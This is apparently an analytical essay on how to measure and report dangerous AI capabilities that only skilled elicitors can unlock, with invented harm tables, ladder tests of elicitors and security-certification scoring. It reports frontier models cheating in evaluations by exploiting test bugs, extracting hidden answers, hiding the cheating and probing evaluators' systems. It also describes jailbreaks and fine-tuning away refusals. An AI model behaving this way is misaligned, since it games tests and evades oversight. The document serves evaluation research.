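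Safeguards add the most protection when an attacker needs two kinds of skill. A biologist who could use a model's advanced help may not know how to get past its refusals, and a skilled jailbreaker may know no biology. But if the jailbreaker publishes a jailbreak, the biologist can download it and get past the refusals without the two ever meeting.

### The harm table after packaging

Suppose that, in the invented example, somebody packages the experts' method so that practitioners get the same uplift of 0.3 as experts. The number of people in each group, the yearly attempt rate of one in a million and the novices' uplift stay the same.

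| Actor tier | Uplift before | Uplift after | Extra successes per year before | Extra successes per year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Practitioners | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Experts | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |
| Total | | | 0.00215 | 0.01615 |

The total rises about seven and a half times, from one extra success every 465 years to one every 62. Practitioners now account for 93% of it. The experts' contribution hasn't changed and is still tiny, so a developer who counted only the people who could use the capability on the day of the test would miss nearly all of the harm.

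The increase is much larger if the capability was expert-only at first. The total then starts at the experts' 0.00015, and packaging the capability for practitioners raises it to 0.01515, about 100 times as much. Because this example has 100 practitioners for every expert, even a package that gave practitioners 1% of the experts' uplift would double the total. If experts were ten times as likely to attack, as in Righetti's estimate, the package would have to give practitioners 10% of the experts' uplift to double it.

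A developer can account for this possibility before anyone has built a package. If there is a 20% chance that practitioners will have one throughout the coming year, the expected total is 0.8 × 0.00015 + 0.2 × 0.01515, or about 0.003, which is 21 times the figure for experts alone. How far an expert-only capability should count therefore depends more on the chance that the experts' method spreads than on the number of experts, and nobody has a good estimate of that chance.

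### Can anyone package hands-on skill?

The obvious objection to expecting expert-only capabilities to spread is that a lot of expertise isn't in the instructions. An experienced laboratory worker notices that a culture looks wrong, or handles a fragile sample in a way that no protocol describes. These skills can't spread as quickly as a jailbreak or a scaffold, which can reach people around the world in an afternoon. Chan and colleagues conclude that tacit knowledge and the physical work itself remain substantial barriers, and the laboratory trial in which novices did no better with models than without them supports that view.

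The later analysis that Chan and colleagues cite against such trials also found that current models can accurately guide a user through making a live virus from synthetic DNA. That is worrying, but it doesn't tell us how often a novice would carry out the guidance correctly. A trial with newer models would be much better evidence.

The other reply is that a machine can do the handling. In three experiments described by Chan and colleagues, scripts from an OpenAI model directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA with the expected sequences. Another system, BioMARS, used language-model agents and a two-armed robot to grow cells about as well as people did by hand. These systems turn some manual skill into software, but someone still has to own the robot, supply the materials and keep it running, so the barrier partly changes from skill to money and access.

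I find the objection convincing for a novice working alone, and weak for hacking, where there is hardly any physical work to do.

 

Tacit skill is also a weaker barrier for practitioners in biology. A trained biologist from a neighbouring field already has most of the manual skill and often a laboratory. They mainly lack the specialist's knowledge of what to do, which, unlike manual skill, can be built into a tool. In the harm table, tacit skill would keep the entries for novices low but would not stop those for practitioners from rising.

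## How could one test how much skill a capability demands?

Nobody seems to have published a standard test for the minimum skill needed to elicit a capability. Most evaluations report what one team elicited, and studies that compare people with different backgrounds usually include only two groups. AISI describes current elicitation methods as "often inconsistent and poorly transferable across models and tasks". But evaluators could build a reasonable test mostly from existing methods, some from AI research and some from the older practice of certifying that IT products are secure.

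METR's March 2024 guidelines sort failures by how easily an elicitor could fix them. They also describe a procedure for careful elicitation, which splits the tasks into a development set and a test set. The elicitors practise on the development set, changing the prompts, the scaffold or the model's training, and use the test set only at the end. If the model does much better on the development set, they have probably fitted their methods to the quirks of those tasks.

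The team begins with basic elicitation. It trains the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it the best available scaffold, which should include at least room to reason, a command line and a way to manage long tasks. Then it looks for the most common causes of failure, fixes what it can and repeats. It can stop when it has dealt with every major cause, or with the top five if new ones keep appearing.

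Some failures will remain on the test set. If a failure is spurious, such as a refusal, the evaluators fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Real failures count against the model, as long as the evaluators tried in good faith to fix that kind of failure during development. The evaluators can treat failures that involve trade-offs as either spurious or real.

METR also wants evaluators to check the procedure by applying it to a model whose abilities they know, or to a password-locked model like those in *The Elicitation Game*. If the model fails even fairly easy tasks, the elicitation may be poor. The team finishes by stating that it knows of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and ideally a second team then tries to do so.

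METR's *Resources* suggests that a small, experienced team could do this level of elicitation within a month, though METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines. METR warns that the result will be too low if the team overlooks an easy fix, and too high if the team dismisses a real failure as spurious.

AISI's checklist deals more with experimental design. Its steps include setting a baseline, choosing the type of analysis, running a pilot study, keeping test material out of the training data, and reporting techniques that didn't work so that colleagues don't waste time on them. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the craft as "evolving norms", which is fair, but it means two teams could both follow the checklist and still differ a lot in skill.

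Both documents help one team get as much as it can from a model, which gives one point on the elicitation curve. To find the skill floor, a tester also has to repeat the test with teams of different skill levels.

### A ladder of elicitors

One way to measure how much skill a capability demands is a ladder test. The tester gives the same model and the same held-out tasks to several groups of elicitors, who differ by set amounts in skill, time, money and access. Each group is a rung. The skill floor is the lowest rung that meets a success threshold fixed in advance, and the skill ceiling is the rung above which results stop improving.

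Zhang divides six attributes of attackers into 29 tiers, which are a good starting point for defining the rungs. The table gives the two ends of each attribute's scale.

| Attribute | Number of tiers | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | 5 | Writes basic prompts in existing products | Redefines what people think is possible |
| Prior knowledge of the subject | 5 | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery |
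| Organisation | 5 | One person or a small cluster | An institution with 100 or more members |
| Infrastructure | 4 | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities |
| Money | 5 | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | 5 | Under 24 hours | More than six months |

The tiers allow 12,500 combinations (5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5), so nobody could test them all. A ladder is one path through them, which the tester has to choose. Zhang describes two attackers who would need different paths. One is a lone researcher who has graduate training in microbiology and several months to work, but under $1,000 and little experience with AI. The other is a group of five criminals who are good with AI and have at least $50,000, but know little about their targets and want results within a week.

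The researcher and the criminals can't be ranked on a single scale of skill, because subject knowledge and skill with the model are different things. A useful series of tests for the researcher keeps subject knowledge at graduate level and raises skill with the model step by step, while one for the criminals keeps skill with the model fixed and raises subject knowledge. A tester who called both "moderately capable" and ran a single series could miss a capability that only one of them can elicit.

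Data on past attackers can help space the rungs. Zhang cites an analysis of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. A ladder meant to represent similar attackers should therefore have most of its rungs below that amount. Zhang has little data for the top of the money scale and calls that tier preliminary.

Each rung also needs an upper limit on skill. Otherwise, a few well-trained people could produce most of the successes on a rung meant to represent beginners. For their study of attack planning, Gupta and colleagues recruited non-experts in chemistry who had completed at least one college-level course in the subject, but not a major or minor.

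Zhang suggests matching the permitted techniques to the testers' skill level, so that low-skill testers might only write prompts while high-skill testers could also fine-tune the model. He wants evaluators to record these choices before the test starts. He also recommends giving testers time to get used to the test environment, because someone who spends the first morning learning the tools will look less capable than a real attacker with weeks to prepare. Each skill level also needs a comparison group that works without the model, since otherwise a high score may only show what those people could already do.

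### Five rungs and a false plateau

Suppose a tester recruits ten people for each of five rungs and gives everyone the same ten held-out tasks, for 100 attempts per rung. All fifty know the subject about equally well. The tester decides beforehand that a 50% success rate counts as reliable. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Rung | Elicitor | Working time | Budget per person | Success rate |
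|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Novice with a chat window | 1 day | $100 | 4% |
| 2 | Regular user with a ready-made scaffold | 1 week | $1,000 | 22% |
| 3 | Programmer who adapts the same scaffold | 2 weeks | $5,000 | 24% |
| 4 | Experienced elicitor who builds a new scaffold | 1 month | $20,000 | 61% |
| 5 | Experienced elicitor who can also fine-tune | 3 months | $100,000 | 63% |

The skill floor is rung 4. It would have been rung 2 with a bar of 20%, so the tester has to choose the bar before seeing the scores. The ceiling also seems to be rung 4, because fine-tuning and two more months of work added only 2 points.

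If the tester had run out of money after rung 3, the results would have shown programmers scoring only 2 points higher than regular users, despite having twice as long and five times the budget. The tester would probably have concluded, wrongly, that the ceiling was rung 2 and that the model could do about a quarter of the tasks at best.

This is a false plateau. In the example, it arises because the ready-made scaffold discards the model's early work once its memory is full. The programmers improved the prompts and added tools but didn't change how the scaffold handled memory, so they failed on the longer tasks too. More skill helped little until somebody fixed this. A token limit that applies to every rung can produce the same pattern.

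The tester could have found a warning sign by reading the records of the failed runs. If most of them failed at the same point for the same reason, a better elicitor might fix that, so the plateau may not be the model's true ceiling. If the model instead failed in many unrelated ways, and several attempts to fix them made no difference, a true ceiling is more likely. Having a very strong team try the tasks early also helps, instead of working strictly upward from the least skilled elicitors.

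A plateau can also appear by chance when there are too few attempts. With 100 attempts per rung, and assuming all attempts are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between rungs 2 and 3 runs from about −10 to +14 percentage points, so the programmers could really have been much better than the regular users, or worse. Measuring the difference between two scores near 60% to within 3 points either way would take about 2,000 attempts per rung, and more in practice, because ten attempts by the same person are not independent.

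Even this small ladder would take fifty people about 1,000 working days, since the working times in the table add up to about 100 days for one person from each rung. The top two rungs would take 84% of that time. The top rungs also matter most for an expert-only capability, so saving time there would lose the most important part of the result.

After the main test, the tester can find out why the rungs scored differently by giving people on one rung a resource from another. If the programmers reach 60% with rung 4's budget and their own scaffold, the obstacle was money, not skill. If novices reach 55% with the finished scaffold from rung 4, then an experienced elicitor is needed only to discover the method. The capability would then have two skill floors, and the lower one would apply as soon as somebody published the scaffold.

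### Scoring difficulty as security laboratories do

Security laboratories face a similar problem when they find a flaw in a product and want to know how capable an attacker must be to exploit it. Many use Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying IT products. Its evaluation manual, Common Criteria (2022), is also the ISO/IEC 18045 standard. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024) confirms that the scheme's documents have the same content as the ISO/IEC versions.

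Evaluators using the manual rate "attack potential" by adding up points for five factors that an attack requires. The table shows the lowest and highest values that *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) lists for each factor. Jeremy O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, a standards organisation for secure devices.

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
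|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (less than a week) | 19 (more than six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (experts in several fields) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (known to only a few people) |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) | 10 (difficult) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several custom-made kinds) |

For example, someone who has forgotten the four-digit code of their own bicycle lock could try all 10,000 codes at four seconds each, which would take about 11 hours, spread over a few evenings. This attempt scores 1 out of a possible 57 points. The point is for time, and every other factor scores 0 because the owner needs no training, secrets or special equipment and has unlimited access to the lock.

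A locksmith might open the same lock in minutes, but their expertise would add points. Under the manual, expertise or equipment can replace time, and evaluators should consider the less "expensive" combination, so the lock still scores 1 however skilled the locksmith is. AI evaluators could apply the same rule. If one person elicits a capability through brilliant prompting and another gets it by paying for a longer run, the capability isn't expert-only, because an amateur could also pay for the longer run.

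The smartcard version of the method rates the work of finding an attack separately from the work of carrying it out, whereas the general manual combines them. If it takes several experts to find an attack but a layman can then repeat it, the attack gets 7 points for expertise in the first phase and 0 in the second. If the experts are needed every time, it gets 7 and then 6. The same distinction would show whether an expert's way of eliciting a capability is ready to be packaged for non-experts.

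Adding the points up would work badly for AI. A layman who needs seven months scores 19, while experts from several fields who need three days score only 9, so the method would rate the layman's attack as much harder. But there are far more laymen than such experts, and several copies of a model working at once might shorten the seven months. According to the manual, its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for each technology.

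The expertise scale also combines subject expertise and prompting skill, which AI evaluators need to separate. If an attack takes more than one kind of expertise, the evaluator normally counts only the highest. An attack that needs moderate skill in both biology and prompting would score the same as one that needs only one of them, although far fewer people have both. The level for several experts applies only when different steps need experts from strictly different fields. No factor covers how often an attack works, although the same prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on another.

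O'Donoghue complains that people already apply the smartcard method to uses its designers never intended, because few established alternatives exist. He considers it too focused on physical attacks and says it doesn't really deal with attacks that combine several parts. He also lists agentic AI as a new consideration in how long it takes to find a software flaw and build an attack on it.

A more basic limit is that laboratories can only score an attack they know about. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from Sweden's certification body, acknowledges that evaluators will typically not recognise flaws that only a very capable attacker could exploit. Testers can miss expert-only capabilities in the same way, and attack potential can't describe how hard a capability is to elicit until somebody has elicited it.

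Evaluators should probably keep the five separate ratings, add ratings for skill with the model and access to it, and leave out the total. They should also describe themselves in the same terms. The European standard EN 17640 does something like this for security tests with a fixed time limit. It defines skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work each task requires (iTeh Standards, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products*, 2022). For example, "two level-three elicitors failed after 20 working days" would be far more informative than "our red team failed".

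### How many failures are enough?

Suppose everyone on a rung fails. How much that tells us depends on how many people tried. If a share *p* of the relevant population could succeed, and the tester draws *n* people from it at random, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* for which this chance is still at least 5% is the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The upper bound is 63% for three people, 26% for ten and 5% for 59. None of the three chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 rated its help as equal to a world leader's. Even if Anthropic had drawn them at random, as many as 63% of similar chemists might have been able to get such help.

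A small share can still be a lot of people. The invented harm table had 50,000 practitioners, so even if all 59 people tested failed, about 2,500 practitioners might still be able to succeed. A single success also leaves the share uncertain. If one of ten people tested succeeds, the 90% interval for the share who could runs from about 0.5% to 39%, so the ability could be very rare or fairly common.

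To find the skill ceiling, the tester wants the panel to include at least one exceptional elicitor. The chance that it includes someone from the top 1% is

1 − 0.99^*n*

If only one person in a hundred is skilled enough to elicit a capability, a randomly chosen panel of ten has about a 10% chance of including such a person, and raising that chance to 95% takes 299 people. A randomly chosen panel of the usual size will therefore probably include nobody skilled enough.

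These figures depend on assumptions that often fail. One is that everyone who could succeed does so during the test. If capable people have an even chance of finding the method in the time allowed, the upper bound doubles, from 26% to 52% for ten people and from 5% to 10% for 59. For three people, the doubled bound is above 100%, so three failures rule out nothing.

Another assumption is that the panellists' results are independent. Ten colleagues who learned the same prompting tricks from one another may all miss the same thing. If they work in five pairs whose members always succeed or fail together, the panel is effectively a sample of five, and the upper bound rises from 26% to 45%.

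Testers rarely choose people at random, and they shouldn't when measuring the ceiling. If careful recruitment raises each panellist's chance of being in the top 1% of elicitors from 1% to 10%, a panel of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one such person, and a panel of 29 has a 95% chance. The tester could screen applicants with harmless practice tasks or, as Palisade did, hold a contest with prizes.

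Selecting the panel can also make it less likely than a random one to include the right person, for example if the tester recruits on academic reputation when the capability mainly requires skill at building scaffolds. A hand-picked panel also can't show how common the necessary skill is. If three out of ten prizewinners succeed, the share of ordinary practitioners who could do so might be tiny or large. A tester who wants to know both the ceiling and the number of people who can reach the floor needs a selected panel and a random one.

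### Successes that don't show what they seem to

Failures can make a capability look harder to elicit than it is, but some successes make it look easier, often because the model was given hints. Zhang suggests giving testers prepared subtasks that stand in for what a knowledgeable attacker would already know, so that the model isn't marked down for steps the attacker could do alone. This is sensible, but a subtask can easily contain the key idea, as when AISLE gave small models the right piece of code.

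Under METR's guidelines, evaluators can fix a failure on the test set if the fix is general information that could go into every prompt, such as today's date or how the tools work. If the model needs a fact or hint specific to one task, the failure stands. If a ladder test also uses Zhang's subtasks, people from the relevant rung should write them before anyone has seen where the model fails. Running some of the tasks without the subtasks would then show how much the subtasks contributed.

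Repeated attempts can also distort the comparison, because elicitors on a rung with a bigger budget get more chances to succeed by luck and can look more skilled than they are. The tester can avoid most of this by scoring only the answer each elicitor finally submits, as long as no program with access to the correct answer helps the elicitor choose what to submit.

Luck can also make one person look unusually skilled. Suppose all ten people on a rung have a true success rate of 30% on ten independent tasks. There is a 38% chance that at least one solves six or more, and a tester might conclude that this person has found a special method. Gupta and colleagues recommend keeping preliminary signals apart from confirmed findings. The tester could check the result by giving the same person new tasks.

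The model itself can also cheat, as METR (2026) found when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of the task. In one task, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

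| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. Excluding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

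AISI has found the same behaviour in hacking tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

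These are rates of attempted cheating, and many attempts may have failed. AISI also calls them lower bounds, because the model it used to detect cheating could have missed some cases. Cheating at these rates could move a skill floor. Suppose that at one rung the model succeeds without cheating in 44% of runs, and in another 12.6% it would have failed but cheats successfully and undetected. The measured success rate would be 56.6%, and the rung would wrongly pass the 50% bar.

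Cheating may also vary from rung to rung. METR thinks a scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats. An elicitor who tells the model to succeed by any means might get a higher score than one who tells it to follow the rules, and the tester could wrongly attribute the difference to the elicitor's skill.

Asking the model whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently disclose cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning wasn't a reliable guide either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of the cases in which it cheated. AISI therefore has people review the records of its capability tests as well, and it knows of no successful cheating in the results it has published. The five-rung ladder would produce at least 500 such records,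 some covering weeks of work.

Tasks with no legitimate solution could make the checking easier, since any success would have to come from cheating or a scoring error. AISI once created such a task by accident. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. Testers who create such tasks on purpose should first cut the test environment off from the internet.

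In hacking tests, it is debatable whether cheating should count as failure. A model that breaks into the scoring software has not done the task, but it has still broken into software, and a real attacker has no reason to follow the rules of a test. Counting these runs as failures could therefore hide a dangerous ability, but counting them as successes would credit the model with an ability other than the one the task was meant to measure. The tester can report the success rate both ways. If the bar lies between the two figures, it remains unclear whether that rung is above or below the skill floor.

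## What should evaluators and developers do about a capability few can unlock?

An evaluator who finds such a capability first has to report it in a way that outsiders can interpret. From "our experts succeeded", they can't tell how rare the experts' skill was or how hard they had to try. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmark tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Under this standard, a developer should at least name the model version, list the active safeguards and describe the elicitation methods. For full credit, it should also give details such as time and token limits, prompt design and fine-tuning data.

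McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report the best score as well as the average in most cases. In one of their invented examples, the average score is 47.3% and the best run scores 68.8%. The best run matters especially for an expert-only capability, because a skilled elicitor might learn how to repeat it. Their standard also covers results under different conditions. In the same example, extra scaffolding raises the average to 52.6%, and a larger budget with the best of five answers raises it to 63.7%, which shows that the score was still rising.

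The standard requires the qualifications of graders and of people in a human comparison group, but its elicitation criteria cover methods and resources, not the elicitors' skill. Two teams could both spend eight weeks on a model and get very different results. For an expert-only capability, a report should therefore also describe who succeeded, who failed and what similar people could do without the model. A short statement, with invented details, might read:

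> We tested a helpful-only version of the model on 20 held-out tasks. Four specialists with at least three years' experience building scaffolds worked as a team for 30 days, with $40,000 of computing and five attempts per task. They completed 11 tasks, while a similar team without the model completed two. Ten professional programmers, each with the same model, time, budget and number of attempts, completed none. When we gave the programmers the specialists' scaffold, they completed seven tasks on average. We are withholding the scaffold, but an independent institute has examined it and confirms this account. We will retest by 1 June, or sooner if a public method produces similar gains.

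Without the result for the borrowed scaffold, a reader would probably conclude that programmers posed little risk. The ten failures are also too few to rule out that about a quarter of similar programmers could succeed without the scaffold.

### How much of the method to publish

Publishing the prompts and the scaffold makes a result much easier for outsiders to check, but it also helps people who want to misuse the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting methods are relatively cheap and easy to apply. A small team, or even one person, could use them to get more out of a publicly available model.

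The invented figures in the harm table illustrate how much harm publishing the experts' method could add. With a 20% chance that practitioners have the method packaged for them, the expected total was about 0.003 extra successful attacks a year. If publication doubled that chance to 40%, the total would be 0.6 × 0.00015 + 0.4 × 0.01515, or about 0.006. Nobody can put a similar number on the benefit of letting others find mistakes in the test, but wrongly ruling out the capability could be much worse than doubling this total.

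As a compromise, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. This works if the third party has enough skill to judge the elicitation and can say publicly if it was poor. But this arrangement doesn't let hundreds of other researchers look for a better method, which is how many improvements in elicitation happen.

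A reasonable test for publishing details is whether they would let less skilled people repeat the result. A developer can usually publish staff numbers, hours, costs and success rates without helping them much. Publishing a general improvement in how scaffolds manage memory is much easier to justify than publishing a finished scaffold for a dangerous task, because the general improvement has many harmless uses and will probably become public anyway.

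Keeping a method secret is also difficult. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways attackers could obtain AI research methods, some of which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Protecting these methods from the most capable states could require isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Few elicitation methods would be worth that much disruption to research, so a developer should assume a withheld method will eventually leak.

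### Matching safeguards to the attacker

If only expert teams with a model's weights can use a capability, protecting the weights matters most. Such teams may need the weights because the capability appears only after fine-tuning that the public service doesn't allow. RAND (2024) defined five levels of attackers who might try to steal weights and five matching security levels, each meant to stop attackers at its level and below.

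| Level | People | Time | Maximum budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited security experience | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, insiders |
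| 4 | 100 people with varied expertise | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Level 3, apart from the insiders, closely resembles the "non-state external threats" in the EU Code of Practice. The jump to level 4 matters because the most capable states can run operations at that level more than 100 times a year, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

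These levels describe skill at stealing a model, not at eliciting its capabilities. RAND wrote that a thief needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture to abuse stolen weights. To use an expert-only capability, the thief would also need an expert to elicit it. A state can hire one, but a criminal group might not know any biologists. This protection is limited, because the group could sell the weights or post them online, where an expert could download them. A developer should therefore choose its security level based on who might steal the weights, even if most of the likely thieves couldn't use the capability themselves.

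Insiders deserve particular attention. RAND puts them at level 3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a large criminal group. A developer's own researchers may also have access to a helpful-only model and know better than anyone how to get results from it. The developer can limit how many employees have access to that version and record how they use it.

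If skilled users can reach the capability through the public service, stronger security for the model's weights won't stop them. Refusals may only slow them down. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, half of the participants with AI access had at least one query refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting past the model, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. A skilled user would probably do better than the average attempt in the test. However, OpenAI also runs separate classifiers that can stop a response, and repeated attempts are more likely to be detected by its monitoring.

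Monitoring is probably more useful than refusals against experts, because they can split a dangerous project into requests that each look harmless. OpenAI says it has improved how Astra's safeguards use context from several conversations. It also blocks a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, but it might never put an expert with a clean record and a plausible job in that group.

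### Giving the full capability to selected users

Anthropic and OpenAI keep some of their models' abilities from the general public. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and Fable 5.1, a version with extra safeguards, to everyone else. OpenAI initially let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cyber work, and planned to extend this access to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

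One objection to vetting is that it admits the people with the skill to misuse the model. A professional security researcher or a biologist at a respected laboratory is likely to pass, and so might someone like Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax attacks. Suppose 500 experts could use a dangerous capability and 400 of them pass the vetting. The programme would keep out only a fifth of the people who could do harm, even if it also turned away millions who couldn't have used the capability.

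This objection is strong against programmes that only check credentials, because the qualifications that suggest someone has a good reason to use an expert-only capability also suggest that they could misuse it. Vetting is more useful if it makes people accountable. The developer can find out who each user is and what they are working on, compare their activity with that purpose, and withdraw access if the two don't match. A few thousand named accounts are also easier to monitor closely than millions of ordinary ones. A determined insider or someone with a stolen login could still evade these checks.

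Restrictions also hinder people with good reasons to use the model. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for some tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. When the system flags a task submitted through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate defensive work. Independent researchers may find it especially hard to get access because they have no well-known employer to vouch for them.

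A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should prepare for a world where everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should work harder to improve cybersecurity. Open-weight models are only months behind on cyber tasks, so restrictions probably can't keep such abilities scarce for long. But a delay of several months is valuable if defenders use it to find and fix flaws. The argument is also weaker in biology, where a software update can't fix the vulnerabilities.

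### Open weights and later elicitation

None of these access controls works once a model's weights are released. RAND notes that securing copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Since release can't be undone, the developer should consider beforehand the best elicitors likely to work on the model while it is still useful, including future ones with better methods than anyone has today.

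OpenAI tried to estimate such a worst case before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imitated an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Their attacker could train gpt-oss further but could not build a model like it from scratch.

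They first trained the larger version of gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while preserving its general abilities. Then they trained one version to get better at biology, using specialist data and web browsing, and another to get better at hacking exercises.

The biology training helped substantially on many tests, partly because the model no longer refused. On OpenAI's biology tests, the trained model still scored below o3, the company's closed model, on all but one, where it scored one point higher. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

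The cyber training made little difference. After practice on 264 hacking exercises, the model improved slightly on professional-level ones, but this could have been chance. Neither it nor o3 ever succeeded on simulated networks without hints. Other techniques, such as choosing the best of several possible actions at each step, added no more than four points. Wallace and colleagues think the model's main limits were general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which more hacking practice didn't fix.

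OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either area. OpenAI then released gpt-oss but withheld the versions with harmful training and published only a general description of how it had made them.

This is much better evidence than a test of the released model alone, which scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer. But the study may have underestimated what attackers could do. The training datasets were fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown software flaws. The scaffolds were simple, and the team didn't try adding more biology to the model's original training. OpenAI had already removed or reduced some of that material, with no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

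The comparison with other open-weight models has the opposite bias. Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same harmful training, so gpt-oss probably looked further ahead of them than it was. This strengthens their conclusion that gpt-oss added little to the existing risk, but it doesn't show that the existing risk was acceptable. If each new open-weight model were only 3 points better than the last, ten releases would add 30 points, even though no single release would look important. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase.

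Later methods may not get much more from an old model, as AISI saw when it gave older models larger budgets. A more capable model released today could improve much more, so the small cyber gains from gpt-oss aren't a safe guide to what attackers could get from its successors.

Developers should be much less reassured that few people can elicit a capability when a model's weights are open than when they are closed, because one expert can share a fine-tuned version with everyone else. Zhang argues that developers should state which attackers they have in mind before they run their tests, especially for open-weight models. Otherwise, a developer could see that only experts had succeeded and then decide to leave experts out of the attackers it considers.

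### How long a rule-out lasts

A rule-out for a closed model also becomes less reliable as people find better methods. One precaution is to act when the model's score is still some way below the danger level. Let *S* be the test team's score and *T* the score that would indicate a dangerous capability. Let *g* be the extra points that a stronger elicitor can get now, *r* the points that better methods add each month, and *t* the number of months until the next test. The rule-out holds only if

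*S* + *g* + *r* · *t* < *T*

Suppose the team scores 30%, the danger level is 50%, a stronger team would score 8 points higher, and new methods add 1.5 points a month. An attacker might then reach 47% after six months (30 + 8 + 9) and 56% after a year. The developer should retest before eight months, when the estimate would reach 50%: (50 − 30 − 8)/1.5 = 8.

The developer could estimate *g* by asking a second, stronger team to test several models and measuring how much it improves on the first team's scores. The average gain would be too low about half the time, so the largest gain is a safer choice. If a new model is comparable to *n* earlier ones, the chance that its gain exceeds all of theirs is about 1/(*n* + 1). That is 17% with five earlier models and 5% with 19. Old gains may be a poor guide, though, since newer models benefit more from large token budgets.

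Adding points to a score as a safety margin works badly when success rises suddenly with skill. In the invented five-rung ladder, adding 20 points to the programmers' score would still have left it below the bar that experienced elicitors passed. For expert-only capabilities, developers should instead build in the margin by testing with elicitors more skilled than the expected attackers.

Some events should lead to a new test before the planned date, such as the publication of a much better scaffold, a large fall in the cost of long runs, a theft of the weights, or an outsider eliciting something that the developer's team couldn't. The developer could try each new technique on a few harmless practice tasks first and repeat the dangerous-capability tests only if the gain is larger than the margin allows.

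Under McCaslin and colleagues' standard, developers should state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and predict how well models will perform in the near future, both of which would help here. If a developer predicts that open-weight models will gain 5 points in six months and they gain 15, its estimate of *r* was probably too low and its retest date too late.

### The cost of too much caution

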